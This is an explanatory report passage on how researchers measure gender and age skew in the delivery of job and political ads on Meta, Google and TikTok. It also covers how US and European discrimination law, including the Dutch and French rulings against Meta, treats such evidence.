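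Meta said in June 2022 that the new system, called the Variance Reduction System, would help housing and job ads reach audiences diverse in age and gender, Deccan Herald reported. But Meta's legal targets for the system covered neither job ads nor age, so Meta could have met them all without showing more job ads to people over 55. Another problem, which Romer-Friedman raised, was that Meta could not correct the delivery of ads it had failed to recognize as job ads. The Sacramento and Poder Latinx ads are examples.

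In December 2023 the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an organization for older Americans, announced that its lawyers had joined the case and said that the EEOC was investigating the charge. The EEOC had already concluded in 2019 that employers broke the law when they excluded women or older people from the audiences of Facebook job ads. A finding in favor of the charge would extend that conclusion to Meta itself. The agency does not appear to have announced a decision on the charge, so it remains an allegation. All the ads in the charge ran before Meta extended the Variance Reduction System to job ads.

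### Political ads in the EU

Meta's European library publishes age and gender breakdowns for ads of every kind, so researchers who use it don't need to rely on misclassified ads. The largest recent study of gender in European delivery, by Bär and colleagues, covers political ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections. The ads came from 453 parties and 968 candidates in 25 countries, who spent over €23 million.

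Men accounted for 54.1% of all views. Populist parties' ads reached a higher share of men than other parties' ads did in 16 of the 22 countries where populist parties advertised, based on an existing classification by political scientists. In Sweden, for example, men made up 71% of the audience for far-right parties' ads, while women made up 56% of the audience for far-left parties' ads.

To separate delivery from targeting, the researchers took the ads with no gender restriction and fitted a statistical model to the gap between men's and women's shares of each ad's views:

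gap = baseline + β × (1 for a populist party, 0 for others) + effects of the controls + country effect + unexplained remainder

The coefficient β is the extra gap for a populist party's ad when everything else in the model is equal. The country effects account for countries where more men than women use Facebook and Instagram. The model also controls for the age range that the party targeted, because the gender mix of users changes with age. In Spain, for example, women are about half of users aged 25 to 34 but 56% of those aged 55 to 64, so a party that targets older people will reach more women without intending to.

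β came out at 6.2 percentage points. When the researchers separated parties by ideology, far-right parties' ads had a gap 7.0 points more favorable to men than centrist parties' ads, and far-left parties' ads had one 7.4 points more favorable to women. The result for populists held up when they matched similar ads from the two groups of parties, shortened the period or dropped some of the controls, although its size changed.

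These steps rule out the gender setting as the explanation and make the age setting an unlikely one, but they don't rule out targeting by interest or location. The model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the gap across ads. Bär and colleagues take the rest as a sign of how much of the platform's behavior remains hidden, but it would also include the effects of any hidden targeting by parties. Their control for competition is limited too, because it counts only the political ads running in the country at the time, whereas a party also bids against shops and employers.

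The control for ad content may make the effect of delivery look too small. The researchers used software to describe each ad's pictures and rate its text as positive, neutral or negative, and they compared ads with similar content. But Meta's delivery system responds to content. If populist parties use pictures that the system tends to show to men, the resulting skew is part of delivery, but the model attributes it to the pictures instead of the party.

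There does not yet seem to be an equivalent study of employers' job ads, although the data for one exist. Researchers could collect every ad for drivers and nurses in the Netherlands over a year, keep those open to all genders and compare the audiences. Unlike the lawyers in the US charge, they could say what share of the ads had a skewed audience. They would have to be careful when controlling for content, because a driving ad and a nursing ad differ in their words and pictures, and holding these equal would remove most of the difference under study. Comparing employers who offer the same job would avoid this problem. Researchers still wouldn't know how uploaded lists affected the audiences, because the library doesn't show them.

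### Viewers whose gender the platform does not know

Published breakdowns by gender leave out viewers whom the platform has not labeled. Corpus and Koenecke ignored these unknown users when they calculated that men received 55% of the impressions in a state agency's clicks campaign on Google. The true figure is:

men's true share = (1 − unknown share) × 55% + unknown share × men's share of the unknown

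This table applies the formula to three possible sizes of the unknown group:

| Unknown share of impressions | Range of men's true share | Men's share of the unknown at which the skew disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.5% to 59.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 44% to 64% | 30% |
| 40% | 33% to 73% | 42.5% |

The measured skew toward men is fairly reliable when the gender of one viewer in ten is unknown, because it would disappear only if nearly all of those viewers were women. If four in ten are unknown, a modest majority of women among them would be enough to erase it. In Corpus and Koenecke's simulations, the skew stayed much the same when unknown users were evenly split or resembled the known ones, and it grew when 58% of them were men.

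Unknown users probably differ systematically from other users. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that they are more often non-binary, and more often poor because people who spend less time online leave less data for inferring a label. Search engines also have more logged-out users than social networks do. In the Durham truck ad, by contrast, men and women together made up 99% of viewers, so men's share could hardly have been below 94% or above 95%. Missing labels can't explain the results in the US charge.

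The state agency's attempt to fix its skew shows how a measure that ignores unknown users can mislead. The agency wanted equal numbers of men and women, so it replaced its single campaign with separate ones and divided the budget between them. Google does not let advertisers target unknown users on their own, but it does let them add the unknown group to men or to women. The researchers therefore used four campaigns, which ran in alternating pairs:

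- women only, alongside men and unknown users;
- men only, alongside women and unknown users.

In the single-gender campaigns, men's measured share fell from 55% to 52.2%. In the campaigns that included users whose gender Google had not labeled, it fell only to 54.7%, a change well within the margin of error. The single-gender campaigns showed the ad to none of these unlabeled users, yet they look fairer on the published figures. An employer's ad could achieve a perfectly even breakdown in the same way, and anyone who saw only the percentages for men and women would not know that a third group had been excluded.

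According to Corpus and Koenecke, LinkedIn and Amazon do not show advertisers an explicit category for missing labels, so advertisers can't calculate a range like those in the table.

Wrong labels are harder to account for than missing ones. Google partly infers gender from browsing. If its software tended to label women who research business loans as men, an ad for business advice would appear to have reached more men than it did. The lawyers in the US charge had more reliable data, because Facebook had required users to state their gender and date of birth when they joined.

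### Evidence from users' own screens

Libraries organize the evidence by ad, but researchers can also organize it by user, recording every ad that appears on a person's screen. They can do this with a panel of volunteers, such as the people in Germany who installed the Who Targets Me browser extension and shared the ads they saw. Researchers can ask the volunteers about their gender, occupation and qualifications, and about their race, which Meta's library never contains. The answers supply the missing labels. Researchers could then compare, for instance, how often White and Black volunteers with a truck-driving license see ads for drivers.

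A panel also provides its own benchmark, the total number of ads each member saw. If a woman on the panel sees 3,000 ads in a month and none is for a driving job, she was evidently online and Facebook had plenty of chances to show her one. That is more informative than a low share of women in a library's breakdown, which might just mean that few women were online.

The main limit of a panel is its size. Suppose a country has 40 million Facebook users, 1,000 of whom have joined a panel, and the haulage company's ad reaches 20,000 people. On average, 0.5 panel members would see it. A panel this small can't measure the audience of any one ad, so researchers have to combine many. With 200 such ads for drivers, they would expect about 100 sightings. If 90 of those were by men, the margin of error on the 90% share would be about six percentage points either way, and larger if a few volunteers accounted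 for many of the sightings.

Volunteers also choose to take part. If 80% of them are men, 80% of sightings will be by men even if Facebook shows the ads equally to men and women. Researchers can correct this by comparing sightings per man with sightings per woman. It is harder to correct for how the women who join differ from other women. Women who install a tool for studying political ads may have unusual jobs or interests, and Facebook may show them different ads as a result. Browser extensions also miss ads that people see in a phone app.

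Automated accounts avoid the problem of self-selection. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used them to test whether TikTok obeys the EU's ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. The accounts in each pair had the same gender, location and interests, but one was registered as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Paired-ad tests do the reverse, keeping the users the same and changing the ad.

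The accounts connected through Germany in December 2025. Each spent a day watching, liking and saving videos about beauty, fitness or gaming to establish an interest in that subject. It then scrolled through TikTok's main feed for an hour a day over ten days, watching only videos that matched its interest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, which followed politics, because their software was poor at classifying what those accounts were shown.

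A vision-language model sorted the 7,095 videos from the other six accounts. It agreed with two human coders on about nine in ten of the 113 videos they checked. The model found 1,346 commercial videos, which the table divides into ads that someone had paid TikTok to show and other promotional posts, such as those in which an influencer recommends a product:

| Interest | Paid ads, minor | Paid ads, adult | Other promotion, minor | Other promotion, adult |
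|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 148 | 240 |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 45 | 233 |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 44 | 93 |

To detect profiling, the researchers calculated the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, then subtracted the share of ads on that subject shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests. For the adult fitness account, 19% of paid ads were about fitness, compared with 9% for other adult accounts, a difference of about 10 points. The paid ads shown to minors had no consistent pattern of profiling, and Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's system for paid ads complied with the ban. For the other promotional posts, the differences for minors' accounts were between 84 and 93 points.

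The researchers emphasize that these figures are five to eight times larger than those for adults' paid ads, but that compares promotional posts with paid ads. Adults' differences for the same promotional posts were between 60 and 87 points, so TikTok's recommendations matched everyone's interests closely, and minors' somewhat more closely. This is unsurprising, because such posts are ordinary videos in the feed and each account had liked only videos on one subject.

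Most of this promotion would never appear in an ad library. EU law defines an advertisement as something a platform receives payment to promote. TikTok's library has a separate section for other commercial posts, but it includes only those that their creators have declared, and most of the promotional posts in the audit had no such declaration. If the haulage company paid a popular truck driver to praise its jobs in a video, and the driver did not declare it, researchers could find the video on users' screens but not in the library.

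The audit's small size makes its findings about paid ads uncertain. The three minors' accounts saw 28 paid ads in total. The beauty account saw 21 of them, which was more than its adult counterpart saw. With only one pair of accounts for each interest, the audit can't show whether that reversal reflects beauty ads in general or just those two accounts. The significance tests treat every ad as a separate observation, but each account's feed depended on what it had watched before, so for generalizing to other users, the sample is closer to three pairs of accounts than to 1,346 ads.

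An audit of job ads could use the same design with pairs of accounts that differ in gender, but it would need far more accounts. The six accounts in the TikTok audit saw 543 paid ads in 60 hours of scrolling, so if one in a hundred had been a job ad, there would have been about five to compare. The accounts would also have to look like job seekers to the platform. Those in the TikTok audit were new and had a single interest, whereas a real truck driver has years of activity that Meta can use to predict what she will click on.

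## What library evidence can prove in law

An ad's content can break US law regardless of who sees it. Other claims concern people who never saw the ad, and for these a complainant needs targeting and delivery data, which Meta's library withholds for ordinary US job ads.

| Claim | What the complainant has to show | What the library shows for a US job ad |
|---|---|---|
| The ad indicates a preference | How an ordinary reader would understand it | The ad itself |
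| The employer excluded a group by targeting | The employer's settings or uploaded lists | Only that the ad ran |
| Meta used sex or age to choose viewers | What data the delivery system used, and how | Only that the ad ran |
| Delivery has a disparate impact | A disparity and the practice that caused it | Only that the ad ran |

### Ads that indicate a preference

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers, employment agencies and unions from publishing job ads that indicate a preference based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but no exception for race. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has a similar ban for age. The Fair Housing Act's ban is broader because it applies to anyone who makes or publishes a housing ad, including a newspaper.

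Newspapers used to sort job ads under headings such as "Male Help Wanted" and "Female Help Wanted", so an ad for a driver could exclude women by its placement even if its wording was unobjectionable. The EEOC's regulations treat placing an ad in such a column as expressing a preference. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order, based on a city ordinance, against a newspaper whose columns were headed "Jobs–Male Interest" and "Jobs–Female Interest". The Court rejected the newspaper's free speech defense because the ads proposed illegal hiring.

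The EEOC's age discrimination regulations list terms that a job ad may not normally contain, including "young", "boy", "girl", "college student", "recent college graduate" and "age 25 to 35". The law protects only older workers, so an employer may advertise for retirees. A researcher can search the library for the listed terms, although Meta's unreliable phrase search will miss some ads. A match isn't always a violation, because a federal appeals court held in 1975 that an ad's context matters more than trigger words. For example, "join our young company" might describe a firm founded last year.

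Courts decide whether an ad indicates a preference by asking how an ordinary reader would naturally interpret it. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court described this reader as neither the most suspicious nor the most insensitive of citizens. A plaintiff does not have to prove the advertiser's intent, which removes the main obstacle to drawing conclusions from pictures. A haulage company that chose its photographs carelessly could still be liable for the message they conveyed.

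The standard also suggests a better way to study the ads than counting the men and women in them. Researchers could show people an employer's ads and ask whether the company seems to want men. Their answers would be closer to what a court has to decide than a finding that 83% of the pictures show men.

A researcher who finds an unlawful ad in the library can't necessarily sue over it. In 1972 an appeals court let a man sue United Air Lines over an ad for flight attendants in a "female" column, but only if he had a real interest in the work and the ad had deterred him from applying. The library can help such a job seeker find and preserve an ad that would otherwise disappear when it stopped running.

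### From housing ads to pictures of workers

The Black plaintiffs in *Ragin* alleged that the newspaper's housing ads had pictured thousands of people over 20 years, almost all of them White. The court let the case proceed because a jury could reasonably find that ads picturing only one race indicated a racial preference. In 1993 the same court upheld a judgment against a New York property company over its use of White models.

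Nagaraj Rao and Korolova argue that these cases can reasonably be extended to job ads. They quote legal scholarship that compares all-White housing ads with the old newspaper columns, because both can discourage people from pursuing an opportunity. The wording of the laws supports this argument, since Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both prohibit ads that indicate a preference. The researchers also cite a 2004 settlement in which the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch agreed to make its marketing materials reflect the makeup of the US population. The settlement is weak legal authority because settlements don't establish what the law requires, and because the dispute also concerned whom the company hired and which jobs it gave them.

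There are also good arguments against extending the housing cases. One is that they conflict. In 1991 a different appeals court rejected a similar claim against the *Cincinnati Enquirer*. It held that a single ad with a few White models was not enough to violate the law, and it refused to treat separate ads from different advertisers as one message. By that reasoning, a count showing that most truck advertisers picture men would prove nothing against any one of them.

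Readers may also interpret pictures of workers differently from pictures of residents. The models in a housing ad are usually hired, so a reader has no reason to think that their race reflects that of the building's tenants. A photograph of a truck driver may show an employee, and an ordinary reader could take it as a description of the current staff rather than a preference about applicants. This argument is weaker when the employer uses stock photographs. The housing cases also arose when federal housing regulations directed advertisers to use models representing both majority and minority groups. The EEOC's regulations on job ads cover wording and column headings, not photographs.

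Repetition is harder to establish on Facebook than in a newspaper. A regular reader of the *New York Times* could have seen its housing ads for years. If the haulage company uses 20 pictures of men, a woman on Facebook might see only one, while the researcher sees all 20 in the library. The full set is evidence of what the company published, but there may be no ordinary reader who saw all of it. A court that required a repeated message would need to know how many of the pictures reached the same people, which the library doesn't show.

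A discrimination claim based only on one photograph of one man is weak. It would be stronger if the ad's text asked for "guys who can handle the road", or if the company showed only men in dozens of ads over several months. No widely cited decision seems to have settled when pictures alone can violate Title VII's ban on discriminatory job ads.

### Claims about people who never saw the ad

The EEOC's 2019 findings against employers who had excluded women or older people on Facebook applied the same ban to targeting. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi argue that limiting who can see a job ad by sex or age "plainly indicates a preference", so neutral pictures and text are no defense. But because the ad's content doesn't reveal the violation, a complainant needs the employer's targeting settings. One possible source is a man who received the ad and can share the notice that the advertiser wanted to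 reach men.

If the employer targeted everyone, a claim about delivery can take two forms. One is disparate treatment, as in the truck drivers' charge, which alleges that Facebook's algorithm relies on gender and age to limit who sees job ads. To prove this, the complainants need evidence of what data the system uses and how those data affect its decisions. A skewed audience supports the allegation but could also result from other advertisers' bids. A Title VII claim against Meta must also show that the law covers the company's role, for example as an employment agency, because Meta is not the employer offering the job.

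A disparate impact claim does not require proof that the system uses gender. Under Title VII, the complainant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the complainant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

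The law allows a complainant to treat a decision-making process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This could help with ad delivery, where predictions, bids and pacing all contribute to one score. It would not help a complainant who can't separate Meta's delivery from the employer's targeting. Age claims face a further obstacle because two federal appeals courts have held that outside job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. In those regions, a complainant would probably have to challenge a shortfall of older viewers as disparate treatment.

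### Obtaining the missing data

Complainants can run experiments with their own ads without anyone's permission, but these experiments do not identify a particular job seeker who missed a particular employer's ad. Complainants need records from the employer or the platform to identify that person.

The EEOC can subpoena evidence relevant to a charge, so it could demand the targeting, uploaded lists and audience of every truck-driving ad over a year, not just the few that Meta classed as issue ads.

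The parties to a private lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other through discovery. But a judge may dismiss the case before much discovery takes place, so the plaintiff first has to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Library examples and experiments are useful at this stage even if they would not win a trial. In 2023 a California appeals court revived a lawsuit by Samantha Liapes, who said Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She did not yet have to prove this, because the court was deciding whether the conduct she alleged would violate state law.

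A plaintiff who asks a court to intervene early has to persuade it with less evidence. In July 2026 Judge William Orrick declined to block 26 disputed terminations at Meta, where employees alleged that discriminatory AI had been used to fire them. The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026) identifies proof as their basic problem and quotes the judge: "They were not in the rooms". Job seekers have the same difficulty with an ad auction that runs on Meta's servers.

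### Disparate impact in the United States in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact against employers. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The EEOC also decided to stop its disparate impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Someone who suspects that Meta's ad delivery unintentionally harms women can therefore no longer expect the EEOC to obtain the delivery data for them.

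On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, answered a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, by concluding that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the office also called for stricter proof that a specific policy caused a specific disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. An outsider studying ad delivery would find causation especially hard to prove, because different causes can produce the same audience.

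The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be held liable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still rely on it in court, as a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out. They normally have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but they can sue after it closes the charge without a finding. However, they lose the agency's help in obtaining evidence, and defendants can now repeat the Justice Department's constitutional arguments.

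The EEOC was also moving to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices with unintended discriminatory effects. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The agency's commissioners also voted 2–1 on a proposal to stop collecting workforce demographic reports from employers, though the law firm Seyfarth said the vote alone did not end the reports. Without them, investigators would find it harder to compare the people in a company's ads with its own staff rather than with a national average.

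Housing law is moving in the same direction. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its disparate impact regulations, including their rules on the burden of proof. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide when such claims are possible, without the regulations to guide them. The department can't overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognizing disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

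These changes leave in place the ban on ads that indicate a preference. Someone can still file a complaint about an ad that says "men wanted", even if the EEOC never investigates another disparate impact claim. The current policy therefore makes an ad's text and images relatively more important as evidence, although its delivery may exclude far more people.

### The Dutch and French decisions

European equality law gives complainants more help with missing data. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender when showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. The complainants were Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization.

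The complainants' main evidence was Global Witness's experiment with real vacancies. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of the people shown ads for stereotypically male jobs, and women made up 78.6% of those shown ads for stereotypically female jobs. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the Institute decided the research raised a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it.

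Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not refute that using it could promote stereotyping. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralize it. Meta had not shown that it did so. This duty matters to outsiders because a company can't meet it by pointing out that nobody else can measure the problem.

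The French Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the authority found Meta's system treated users differently because of their gender and so discriminated indirectly. As reported, the French finding directly describes how the system works, while the Dutch one rests on Meta's failure to rebut a presumption. Neither body had to determine how much of the skew came from gender as an input and how much from users' past behavior.

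### Why the burden of proof matters

EU rules on sex discrimination require complainants to establish facts from which a court or other competent body may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that it did not discriminate. US law also shifts part of the burden in a disparate impact case, but only after the complainant has proved that a practice caused the disparity.

Suppose 90% of the viewers of the haulage company's Dutch ad are men, and the library doesn't show whether an uploaded list, rival bids or Meta's predictions caused the imbalance. A US complainant with no further evidence would lose because she has not shown that Meta's predictions are the more likely cause. If a Dutch court accepted the same figures as enough for a presumption against Meta, Meta would lose unless it could show that the list or rival bids caused the imbalance. Meta has the lists and auction records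 it would need to show this.

The rule determines which side loses if no one narrows the range of possible explanations, but it does not itself narrow that range. This makes partial data more useful, because complainants need only enough to justify asking for an explanation, not enough to provide one.

The EU's highest court has applied this approach to hidden systems since 1989. Women at the Danish company Danfoss earned less on average than men under a pay system that employees could not understand, so the court held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. By the same logic, a platform that withheld all its delivery data might strengthen the case against itself.

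The presumption still requires persuasive facts. Bannor told Anadolu Agency that the experiment had also found differences between age groups, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. An audience that is 55% men would be weaker evidence than one that is 90% men, particularly if men made up 55% of the country's Facebook users. Complainants need a sensible benchmark and enough viewers to rule out chance.

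### The force of the decisions and what followed

Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch decision is not legally binding, but that a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. A Dutch lawyer quoted in the article said the decision could also lead the data protection regulator to impose fines or order changes to the algorithm. The complainants had filed complaints with the Dutch and French data protection authorities.

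The French authority issued recommendations and gave Meta three months, until early 2026, to act. It can't fine a company for ignoring its recommendations, but it can publish a special report and present its views in court.

Meta argued during the Dutch proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, and declined to comment to CNN on the outcome. It rejected the French decision in November 2025. As of mid-October 2026, neither decision appears to have led to a court judgment or an announced change in how Meta delivers job ads in Europe. Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent because it was the first time an equality body in Europe had confirmed that a big technology company had such a duty of care.

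A new complaint could supplement experiments with the gender breakdowns that Meta's library publishes for employers' own ads in both countries. It could also ask a court to make Meta explain the imbalances.
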